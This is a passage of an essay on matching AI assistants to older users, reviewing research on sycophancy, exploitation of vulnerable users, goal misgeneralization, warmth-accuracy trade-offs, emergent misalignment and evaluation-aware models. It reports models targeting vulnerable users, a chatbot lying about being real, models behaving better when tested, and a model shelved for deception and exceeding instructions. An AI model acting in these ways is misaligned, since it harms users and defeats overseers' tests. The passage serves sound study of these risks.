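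This experiment challenges the matching principle more than any other. The model inferred a disposition from what it knew about each user and adjusted its behaviour, as Lindenberger and colleagues want a person-specific device to do. If the outcome is approval, the results even show the kind of crossover that Pashler and colleagues look for, because each group rates a different treatment highest. But judged by how much users benefited, the same adaptation was disastrous for the people it singled out. A matching effect is therefore useful only if it improves an outcome worth improving.

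The damage would also be easy to miss. If 2% of users are vulnerable, an auditor who reads the conversations of 50 random users has a 36% chance of seeing none from a vulnerable user. The model that had learned to target this small group scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training.

Two defences worked only partly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations often helped more. In the booking setting, though, the resulting model stopped lying but steered people away from booking at all, which is harder to spot. When the researchers let the therapy model reason before it answered, its reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice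 as for the user's own good.

These experiments used simulated users, and the researchers decided in advance what the vulnerable ones would reward. The largest model they tested was small by current standards. But the argument depends only on a few people rewarding bad advice, which seems a safe assumption for any product with millions of users.

#### What newer models do

Some newer models are much better at resisting this kind of behaviour, but others are not. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a hidden sales goal of the sort a business might put in its assistant's instructions. In one case, an airline customer who had to choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund said money was extremely tight. The model recommended the refund every time when it had no sales goal, but when given the goal, it cited her lack of money as a reason to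 take the voucher.

To test for targeting, the researchers changed one sentence in each message to present the customer as either short of money or financially comfortable, or as either anxious or calm. Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used distress or money worries to support it. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol pushed it in at most 2.1% of replies. GPT-5.4-mini exploited customers who were short of money less often than comfortable ones, but the newest Gemini model in the test exploited disclosed money worries 21.6 points more than the comparison, after allowing for its behaviour without a goal.

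Overall, models did not exploit customers more when those customers had nobody to talk to. When models did use a customer's isolation, their most common tactic was to offer themselves as someone to rely on, which is worrying if the customer is an older person who lives alone.

Detection has also improved. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers that distinguished exploitative sales talk from ordinary sales talk with 79% accuracy from the reply alone, and 83% when given the customer's message too. Existing language models that were simply asked the question reached at most 62%. The trained classifiers did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data, so one trained on money worries might miss the exploitation of someone's poor memory.

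These models were following an instruction, whereas the model in the 2024 experiments had learned whom to target without being told to. The newer results therefore can't show whether training a current model on users' ratings would produce the same behaviour. They do show that a developer can build a model that mostly refuses to exploit people. Users' ratings are unlikely to reveal which models refuse. In a study by Sabour and colleagues, cited by Jiang and colleagues, advisers with a hidden objective made the odds of people choosing the inferior option five to eight times as high, and people still rated those advisers as helpful.

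### The man who went to meet a chatbot

On 25 March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, set out to catch a train to New York to visit "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot persona on Facebook Messenger that he believed was a real woman. He fell near a car park on the way, injured his head and neck, and died three days later (Horwitz, 2025, *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, Reuters).

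Wongbandue had a stroke in 2017 and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife had booked a dementia screening, but the first appointment was three months away. She hid his phone, his daughter tried to talk him out of the trip, and his son called the police, who said they couldn't stop him from leaving.

His whole exchange with the chatbot was about a thousand words long. He told it he had had a stroke and was confused. According to Horwitz, he never expressed any wish for romantic role-play. The chatbot declared feelings for him, suggested meeting, gave him an address and, when he repeatedly asked whether it was real, assured him that it was. A notice at the top said that AI generated the messages, but the first few messages pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under the persona's name, which had the kind of blue tick Meta uses to mark authentic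 profiles.

Meta's internal rules for its chatbots ran to more than 200 pages. Global News reported that the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved them. The rules allowed romantic conversations, even with children, and didn't require chatbots to give accurate information. They also didn't restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet. After Reuters asked about the document, Meta removed the passages on romance with children but kept those that allowed false information and romantic role-play with adults.

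The political reaction also centred on children. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation on 15 August 2025, as PPC Land reported, and Senator Markey urged Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots. Meta later blocked romantic conversations with teenagers, according to The Decoder (2025). None of this would have protected a man of 76. Four months after his death, a Reuters reporter found that Big sis Billie was still suggesting dates.

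On 29 July 2026, Senators Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Kelly cited the case in letters seeking information from OpenAI and Microsoft for the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026). They asked what safeguards the companies had for older users and people with cognitive impairment, how they checked that these users knew they were talking to an AI, and whether they could alert relatives to worrying conversations. Such an alert might have helped Wongbandue's family, but it would raise the same questions about consent as the messages about missed tablets.

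One death can't show how common such harm is, and nobody has shown that training on approval made this chatbot flirtatious. Current and former employees told Reuters that the rules reflected the company's emphasis on engagement, so people there may simply have chosen this behaviour. The case shows how a system can give a person what he wants without meeting his needs. Wongbandue's daughter thought the chatbot was "giving him what he wants to hear", and she asked why it had to lie. He may well have wanted company, but he also needed to know that nobody was waiting for him, and he had already told the chatbot he was confused.

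### Preferences that the system can change

The conversation also seems to have changed what Wongbandue wanted. At first he addressed Billie as a sister, but later he packed a suitcase to visit her. If an assistant can change a person's wishes, it can score well either by doing what they want or by leading them to want something easier to provide.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this mathematically. Ordinary training assumes one fixed reward function, R. In the paper, R also depends on the person's state of mind, θ, which can change at each step t and which the system's actions can affect. A developer then has to choose which state of mind to judge the actions by. Judging each action by the person's state of mind at the time gives a total reward of Σ R(θₜ, aₜ), where aₜ is the system's action at step t. Judging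 every action by her original state of mind gives Σ R(θ₀, aₜ).

Their example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to want them if the system showed him some. At first he scores such a post at −100, but once converted he scores each further post at +100. The table covers three steps and assumes that showing him nothing scores zero.

| What the system does | Judged by Bob's view at each step | Judged by Bob's original view |
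|---|---|---|
| Shows him nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Shows him three posts | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | −300 |

A system that maximises Bob's approval at each moment will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Following his original preferences avoids this, but if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer recorded them, the system would keep showing him conspiracy posts indefinitely. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*.

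The right answer also depends on facts not included in the numbers. Suppose the system is a coach and the posts are balance exercises, which an older man hates at first and values a month later. The arithmetic is the same, but most people would now favor his later preferences. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining alignment when preferences change. Each either risked encouraging bad influence or was so restrictive that the system would do nothing in many situations.

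Manipulation can improve any measure of fit that relies on what the user currently wants. A companion app could lower a lonely man's misfit score, the gap between the company he has and the company he wants, either by helping him ring an old friend or by gradually persuading him that he doesn't need friends.

### Dependence

It is still unclear whether assistants make people dependent over months or years. Long randomised trials of AI companions for older people seem to be lacking, and the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues was too short to reveal a lasting habit. Cheng and colleagues (2026), in a *Science* paper cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, found that sycophantic AI promotes dependence and makes people less inclined to act prosocially. That finding is a reason to worry about flattery rather than about all use of assistants.

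Studies of students provide better evidence on the narrower question of whether help from an AI leaves people less able to manage alone. Two randomised trials found that students learned more with AI than without it. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.59. It measured learning mostly with supervised pen-and-paper exams, so students couldn't use the AI to answer. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) found a gain of 0.23 among 334 students. Those with unrestricted access to the tutor did better than those who had to read alone first.

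That last result is evidence against a simple version of the idea that assistants should make people struggle before helping them. But both trials tested AI for teaching, and an assistant that does a task for someone may have a different effect. The trials also provide little direct evidence about an 82-year-old, who may find it harder to regain a skill she has stopped using.

### What developers could reward instead

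A developer could reward long-term outcomes. For the woman with the letter, that might mean rewarding the assistant when she pays on time rather than when she taps a button. The information would take weeks to arrive, would depend on many things besides the answer, and might require access to her bank account. The outcome would also have to be one the assistant can't improve by changing her mind. Carroll and colleagues show that, under fairly weak conditions, maximising people's satisfaction over a long enough period always gives a system some incentive to influence them. Rewarding her satisfaction after a year could therefore make matters worse, whereas whether a bill has been paid doesn't depend on how satisfied she is.

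*Reflective endorsement* is an easier option, which means asking people to judge an answer after they have had time to think and know what happened. Suppose that, a month later, only 30% of the people who were told the letter was nothing to worry about still approve of that answer, because most have since received a penalty. If the answer with the deadline keeps its 70% approval, training will now favor it. The method works well for mistakes that come to light, but badly for people who can't remember the conversation or whose values the assistant has changed, since the latter may sincerely endorse the result. Asking people beforehand what kinds of influence they would welcome would help with both problems, although they may guess wrongly.

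For now, the most practical remedy is probably to limit what an assistant learns from approval. Users' ratings can reasonably decide how long, formal or chatty an answer should be, but users are poor judges of whether a reassuring answer is true. Developers could apply the same limit to memory. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding or rewriting a user's profile when a task calls for factual correction, and *PersistBench* (2026) counts it as a failure when a stored belief influences an answer that should not depend on it.

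A developer can easily test this limit by asking about the same letter with the woman's profile, with a stranger's, and with no profile. The answers may differ in length and warmth, but all three should give the same amount and deadline.

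## What changes when designers do not fix the system's goals?

If an assistant gives the woman the same deadline with and without her profile, the developer has learned how it handles one letter. Whether the result holds for next month's letter depends on what kind of thing the developer is testing. A physiotherapist who watches her walk along a corridor with a new frame can be fairly confident about how she will manage at home, because walking frames have convenient properties that people rarely mention.

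### What matching takes for granted

The advice to fit a technology to its user assumes that somebody knows how the technology behaves, that a designer can change one feature without affecting the others, that the technology stays the same after the user takes it home, and that its performance in a test predicts its performance in use.

A walking frame meets all four quite well. Its maker knows how much weight the legs can bear. The physiotherapist can raise the handles by two centimetres without loosening the brakes. The rubber feet wear down slowly, and anyone can turn the frame over to check them. The clinic corridor is an imperfect test, because a frame that is steady there may still catch on a rug at home, but a look at the user's floors will reveal most of what could go wrong.

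A large-button telephone is nearly as easy to match to its user. Its maker chose what each key does and can check all twelve in a minute. Bigger keys help a woman with a tremor dial without changing what she hears when her daughter answers. If she can make a call in the shop, she can probably make one at home.

Theories of person-environment fit mostly concern objects like these. When the retired teacher on the third floor broke her hip, her family could work out what had gone wrong because the stairs had stayed the same while her competence changed.

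### Several goals can fit one training record

A telephone maker decides what a key does and wires it that way, but the developer of an assistant can only reward behaviour. The score depends only on what the model does, so two models with different internal tendencies can score the same in training and act differently afterwards.

A system's *goal* here is the result its behaviour tends to bring about across many situations, whether or not the system wants anything. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that perform well in training but competently pursue the wrong goal in new situations, even though their developers specified the right one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin and for nothing else. In training, reaching the end of the level also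 meant reaching the coin. The program learned to go to the end of the level, which was no longer right when the coin was somewhere else.

The same thing could happen with a medication assistant. Suppose a developer trains one in a clinic and gives it a point for each confirmed dose. A nurse confirms a dose only after watching the patient swallow the right tablet, so the assistant is rewarded for exactly what the developer wants. At home, patients confirm their own doses by tapping "taken" on a screen. Two strategies would have earned every point in the clinic.

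| Situation | Strategy that gets the right medicine taken | Strategy that gets a confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic: she swallows the tablet and the nurse confirms it | One point | One point |
| Home: she taps "taken" to stop the reminders, but the tablet is still in the box | Asks her to look in the box | Records the dose and stops |
| Home: she swallows the tablet but forgets to tap | Checks before reminding her again | Keeps reminding her, at the risk of a double dose |
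| Home: her doctor has stopped the tablet and she refuses it | Suggests ringing the pharmacy | Presses her until she taps |

Nothing in the clinic's data distinguishes these strategies. The formula for preference training gives a rough idea of how much extra data would help. Suppose the two strategies lead to different behaviour in a share d of the training episodes, and the confirmation strategy earns nothing in those. The average scores then differ by d, and training multiplies the odds of the better strategy by

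e^(d / β)

When d = 0, this factor equals 1, so training leaves the odds unchanged. If β is 0.05, as in the example of the insurer's letter, and one episode in a hundred separates the strategies, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.22, from even to about 55 to 45. Making the better strategy 55 times as likely as the other would require such episodes to make up a fifth of the training. Real training isn't limited to two strategies, and a model might learn to handle these episodes as special cases, which would improve its score in the clinic without determining how it behaves at home.

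Unlike the failure in which the developer rewarded approval instead of benefit, this one occurred even though the reward was right. The training situations were too narrow to show which of two habits had earned the reward. Both faults can occur together, for example if the developer later continues training on the taps themselves.

Making a system more capable doesn't necessarily help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes a system that acts incompetently in a new situation from one that competently pursues the wrong goal, and notes that improvements which fix the first problem can make the second worse. For example, a clumsy assistant that seeks confirmations will annoy its user, but a more capable one might learn that she confirms more readily when it mentions her daughter.

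There is good reason to hope that assistants will do better than the program with the coin, which started with no idea what coins were for. A language model has already learned from a great deal of writing about medicine and nagging. When the training record fits two goals equally well, the model's starting tendencies determine which one it learns, and a language model may well start closer to the sensible one. But the developer can't confirm this from the scores, which would be the same for either goal. The developer has to invent situations in which the two goals would lead to different behavior, and will miss the ones that nobody thinks of.

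### Making an assistant warmer

The handles and brakes of a walking frame have separate screws. A language model has nothing equivalent, because the same billions of numbers affect its tone, its facts and everything else it does. A little calculus shows why this matters. Write θ for the model's numbers, W for how warm its answers are and A for how accurate they are. A small training step towards warmth moves θ by η∇W, where ∇W is the direction in which warmth rises fastest and η is the size of the step. Accuracy then changes by approximately

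η (∇A · ∇W)

This product is zero only if the direction that increases warmth has no component along the direction that increases accuracy. The separate screws on a frame guarantee that. In a language model, nobody arranges it, and the product can be positive, negative or different for different topics, so designers have to measure it.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, measured how training a model to be warmer affects its accuracy. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from 1,617 real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite each reply as if it came from the user's closest and most supportive friend, without changing any facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested each model on questions with checkable answers, both before and after the training.

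| Type of question | Rise in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical reasoning | 8.6 points |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.2 points |
| General knowledge | 4.9 points |

Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points, after adjusting for differences between models and tasks. The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points is well above these averages, which are safer to quote. Even the average increase is serious, since the warm models would give about 86 more wrong answers per thousand medical questions.

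The errors affected some users more than others. When the message also expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models was 11.9 points, compared with 6.8 for the same questions on their own. When the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the gap was 11 points. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives an example that matters to older people. When asked whether coughing can prevent a heart attack, most models call the idea a hoax, but a warmer one might treat it as an interesting possibility.

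Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on one of them. They refused plainly harmful requests at similar rates. Their answers were shorter, but controlling for length reduced the effect only to 6.99 points. In the most convincing check, the researchers trained two of the models on cold, direct replies instead, and error rates ended up anywhere from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. They had made the cold replies by stripping the warmth out of the warm ones, so the text had been rewritten twice, yet training on it did little harm to accuracy.

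Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. This matters to anyone who writes "be kind to my mother" in an assistant's settings, though a mild request may do much less harm than an order to be her closest friend. The models date from 2024, and a developer with more elaborate training could probably do better. The result still complicates matching. Older adults had preferred a warm assistant to a blunt one, and a developer who acted on that preference in the most obvious way would have given them worse medical answers, especially when they were sad.

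Later work suggests that the training data are part of the cause. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training also made models easier to jailbreak, or trick into harmful answers they would normally refuse. This goes beyond what Ibrahim and colleagues found with plain requests. Cheung and Yang then rewrote the training conversations so that the users were disagreeable and the assistant stayed warm while calming things down, and training on these reduced the problem. Perhaps the earlier models had learned that warmth means going along with people, because the friendly replies they trained on were mostly replies to friendly people. If so, a developer can separate warmth from compliance, but first has to know that the model has learned them together.

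### Narrow training with broad effects

A designer might have guessed that changing a model's warmth or its agreement would affect the other, since the two go together in people. Other side effects are harder to predict. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user. They then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about a fifth of its answers were badly misaligned, including dangerous advice and remarks that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to those questions.

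A control experiment helps explain this. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security, training on the same code didn't produce the broad change. Secretly harming a user fits a certain sort of character, and training the model on that one trait apparently strengthened the rest of the character.

One worry for an older person's assistant is that a company might train the model to do something narrow and slightly unethical, such as steering customers away from refunds. The company might expect the model to become less helpful only about refunds, but it could also become less honest about medication. Nobody has shown that such mild training would have this effect, and most of the experiments used deliberately bad data.

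*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven, with some questions affected much more than others. The researchers tried different schedules for the same narrow training but found no strong example of one that taught the task as well and did less damage elsewhere. However, the model's internal activations on a question before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. A developer might use this to decide which questions to check first.

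The damage also seems repairable. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025) reports that further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored a misaligned model's good behaviour, so a developer who notices the problem can often fix it. But the developer has to check for such damage, whereas the physiotherapist has no reason to check whether raising the handles has affected the brakes.

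### Fitting something that keeps changing

A frame that fits someone one day will still fit the next, but an AI assistant can change in that time because its memory has grown, the company has rewritten its hidden instructions, or a new model has replaced the old one. An assistant may also answer the same question differently an hour later, because assistants usually choose each word partly at random.

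Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. On one task, identifying prime numbers, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the later version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. Those models are long retired and the task was artificial, but the cause is relevant because a written instruction is the simplest way to fit an assistant to a user, and this one became less reliable between March and June.

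New models now arrive quickly. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, followed it within weeks with GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and had planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Each new version is likely to be better on average, but somebody would have to check that it still follows the request of the woman with the letter for two sentences with the deadline first. Graafmans and colleagues warned that unlearning an interface is harder than learning one, so older users would have a lot to unlearn if their assistant changed its habits every few months.

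Developers could reduce this problem fairly easily. Businesses that build on these models can often choose a dated version and keep it until the developer retires it. A company that makes an assistant for older people could do the same, test each new version with its users' real instructions, and switch only if the answers are still good. Being able to change a model after release also lets developers fix faults quickly. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, which is faster than any manufacturer could replace millions of faulty walking frames.

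### When a test may not predict use

Even without a change of version, a test can only cover so many situations. If a developer checks n conversations and finds no failures, the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with that result is the p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

or about 3/n. After 3,000 clean conversations, the true rate could still be one in a thousand. With a million conversations a day, that would be a thousand failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones. A frightened man who asks about his tablets at three in the morning, in half-finished sentences, may not have a counterpart among them.

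AI models pose a further difficulty that walking frames do not. A model may detect signs that it is being tested, such as an unnaturally neat scenario, and behave better during the test. If it recognises nine out of ten test conversations and behaves perfectly in those, the tester will measure a tenth of the true failure rate, and running more tests of the same kind won't correct the error.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It considers "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" very unlikely, based partly on experience with earlier models and partly on alignment tests. The limitations it lists include the possibilities that models recognize evaluations more often than Anthropic believes, and that some misalignment appears only in particular contexts and is harder to find than expected.

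METR, which independently evaluates AI systems, examined this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed on balance that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR says none of its conclusions changed.

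A misleading answer about a bill is far less serious than a catastrophe, and everyday failures are easier to study because they are common and harmless to stage. But the method is similar, since in both cases someone has to infer from a limited set of tests how a model will behave elsewhere. Limited capability is much less reassuring in the everyday case, because even a weak model can wrongly tell a confused man that he has already taken his tablets.

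In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra points out that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. This is a more general form of the problem with the medication assistant, with the benchmark in the nurse's role.

Tests do catch some problems before release, though. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. OpenAI had previously called the model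 state-of-the-art at using computers and at professional work.

People can reasonably draw opposite lessons from this. Seventeen months after releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI gave up a model it had strong commercial reasons to sell, which is progress in testing. But the company had not intended to build a deceptive model, and discovered only after training that it had built one. For an older user who lets an assistant handle her bank account, its tendency to go beyond its instructions would matter much more than its skill with computers.

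### Character by written instruction

Developers still have a say in what their assistants are like. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long documents that describe how their models should behave, and they use these documents in training, for instance to produce examples and judge answers. Both documents directly address issues that arise in fitting an assistant to an older person.

In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its model, Claude, to give weight to a user's long-term wellbeing as well as the immediate request. It tells Claude not to flatter people or encourage them to use or rely on it more than is good for them. Anthropic considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can write it for them. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can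 provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. This is close to Lindenberger and colleagues' concern with distal effects.

Users can change many of Claude's defaults. They can ask for harsh feedback or swearing, or, if there are no signs of danger, tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about their troubles. Businesses that build on Claude can change more, but they can't remove certain protections for users. For instance, Claude must not manipulate users against their own interests or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. The rule against denying being an AI would have covered Thongbue Wongbandue's questions to Meta's chatbot.

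OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, puts the company's own firm rules first, then instructions from the business that builds a product, then those from the user. Many aspects of tone and style are defaults that users can override. OpenAI tells its models not to be sycophantic, and says the facts in an answer to an objective question shouldn't vary with how the user phrases it. In October 2025 it added a section on respecting users' ties to the real world, which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

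These rules are sensible, and as with a designer's specification for a telephone, anyone can read them and complain if the product falls short. But writing a rule doesn't build it into the system. Even if the document is perfect, the system has to learn the rules through training examples and scores, and several tendencies may fit those equally well.

The evidence on whether models comply with their developers' guidelines is mixed. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the companies' own published guidelines and found compliance gaps of up to 20% across providers. The judges were also language models, including the developers' own, so the figures depend on the quality of the judging, and newer models have since replaced those tested. In more recent experiments by Jiang and colleagues, one of OpenAI's models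 hardly ever pushed the hidden sales goal, so some developers can evidently get a model to follow a rule against manipulation almost completely.

Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) takes a more favourable view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He considers most current language models "pretty well aligned", despite some issues, and would probably trust the considered values of one of them, Claude 3 Opus, over those of a typical person. He remains very worried about future models. He wrote this before the troubles of 2026, and he is not a neutral judge because his employer sells these models. Still, his view probably matches most people's experience. The woman with the letter will usually get a correct and considerate answer, and a good theory should not make that surprising.

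### Older technologies were never neutral

A critic could also object that the walking frame is too simple an example. Peine and Neven (2019), in *From Intervention to Co-Constitution*, criticise gerontechnology for treating ageing as a ready-made problem and technology as the designers' remedy. They argue that ageing and technology shape each other. Designers build their ideas of old people into products, the products influence what it means to be old, and older people use them in ways the designers didn't intend. Someone who wears a fall alarm, for example, is also telling visitors, and themselves, that they might fall.

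In *'But obviously not for me'*, Neven (2010) studied older people who tested a health robot in a laboratory. They cooperated willingly and could see the point of the robot, but thought it was for people who were old and lonely, and didn't see themselves that way. Their goodwill in the laboratory was a poor guide to whether they would use the robot at home. Tests failed to predict use long before there were language models, for reasons unrelated to the machine's goals.

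This criticism weakens the assumption that makers know how their products behave. The maker of a fall alarm knows what the button does, but not what part the alarm will play in someone's life. In this respect an assistant differs from the alarm only in degree, but the alarm's button still does one thing. Peine and Neven's argument concerns how people and products shape each other, while goal misgeneralisation concerns what the product does even when the user is exactly the person its designer had in mind.

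Nor is learning from the user new. Hearing aids that adjust themselves to their wearers' choices have been on sale since the mid-2000s. An invented rule shows roughly how one might work. Each time the wearer picks a volume u, the aid moves its default g a tenth of the way towards it:

g ← g + 0.1 (u − g)

If the default amplification is 20 decibels and she keeps choosing 26, the default rises to 20.6 after one correction and about 23.9 after ten. The designer doesn't know in advance where it will settle, but did choose what the aid learns, how fast it learns and the limits it must stay within. At worst, she gets a hearing aid that is too loud or too quiet, since adjusting the volume can't teach it to do something like tell her that she doesn't need an audiologist.

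The important difference seems to be that the hearing aid's purpose is fixed and the user's behaviour sets one number that serves it, whereas training also sets an assistant's purpose, or at least the tendencies that take its place. SUPPLE++, the interface generator, is like the hearing aid because it always looks for the fastest layout.

Medicines also have entangled effects, which challenges the idea that AI assistants are wholly new. Nobody can redesign a blood pressure tablet to have only the effect the patient wants, and doctors learned about many of its effects from trials and from problems patients reported afterwards. Yet doctors match drugs to patients every day. Entangled features therefore make matching slower and more expensive, but not impossible. The same is true of instability, which regular checks can mostly manage.

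On these points, assistants differ from older technologies greatly, but only in degree. Testing is the exception, because an assistant, unlike anything else gerontechnologists have tried to fit to older people, may behave differently when a situation looks like a test. A blood pressure pill doesn't work better because the patient is in a trial, except through the patient's own expectations.

An agency that sends a carer to a man with dementia can't set her goals, and she may be more patient with him while his daughter is in the room. Families deal with this by checking references, arranging a trial period and visiting unannounced, and they would think it odd to rely on a single interview. These habits may be a better guide to choosing an AI assistant than anything people have learned from choosing walking frames. A developer has one advantage over the family, because it can simulate the same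 difficult evening a thousand times, with small variations, and read everything the assistant says. But a fault that the developer's tests miss may be in millions of homes the next morning, while a bad carer does harm in one home at a time.
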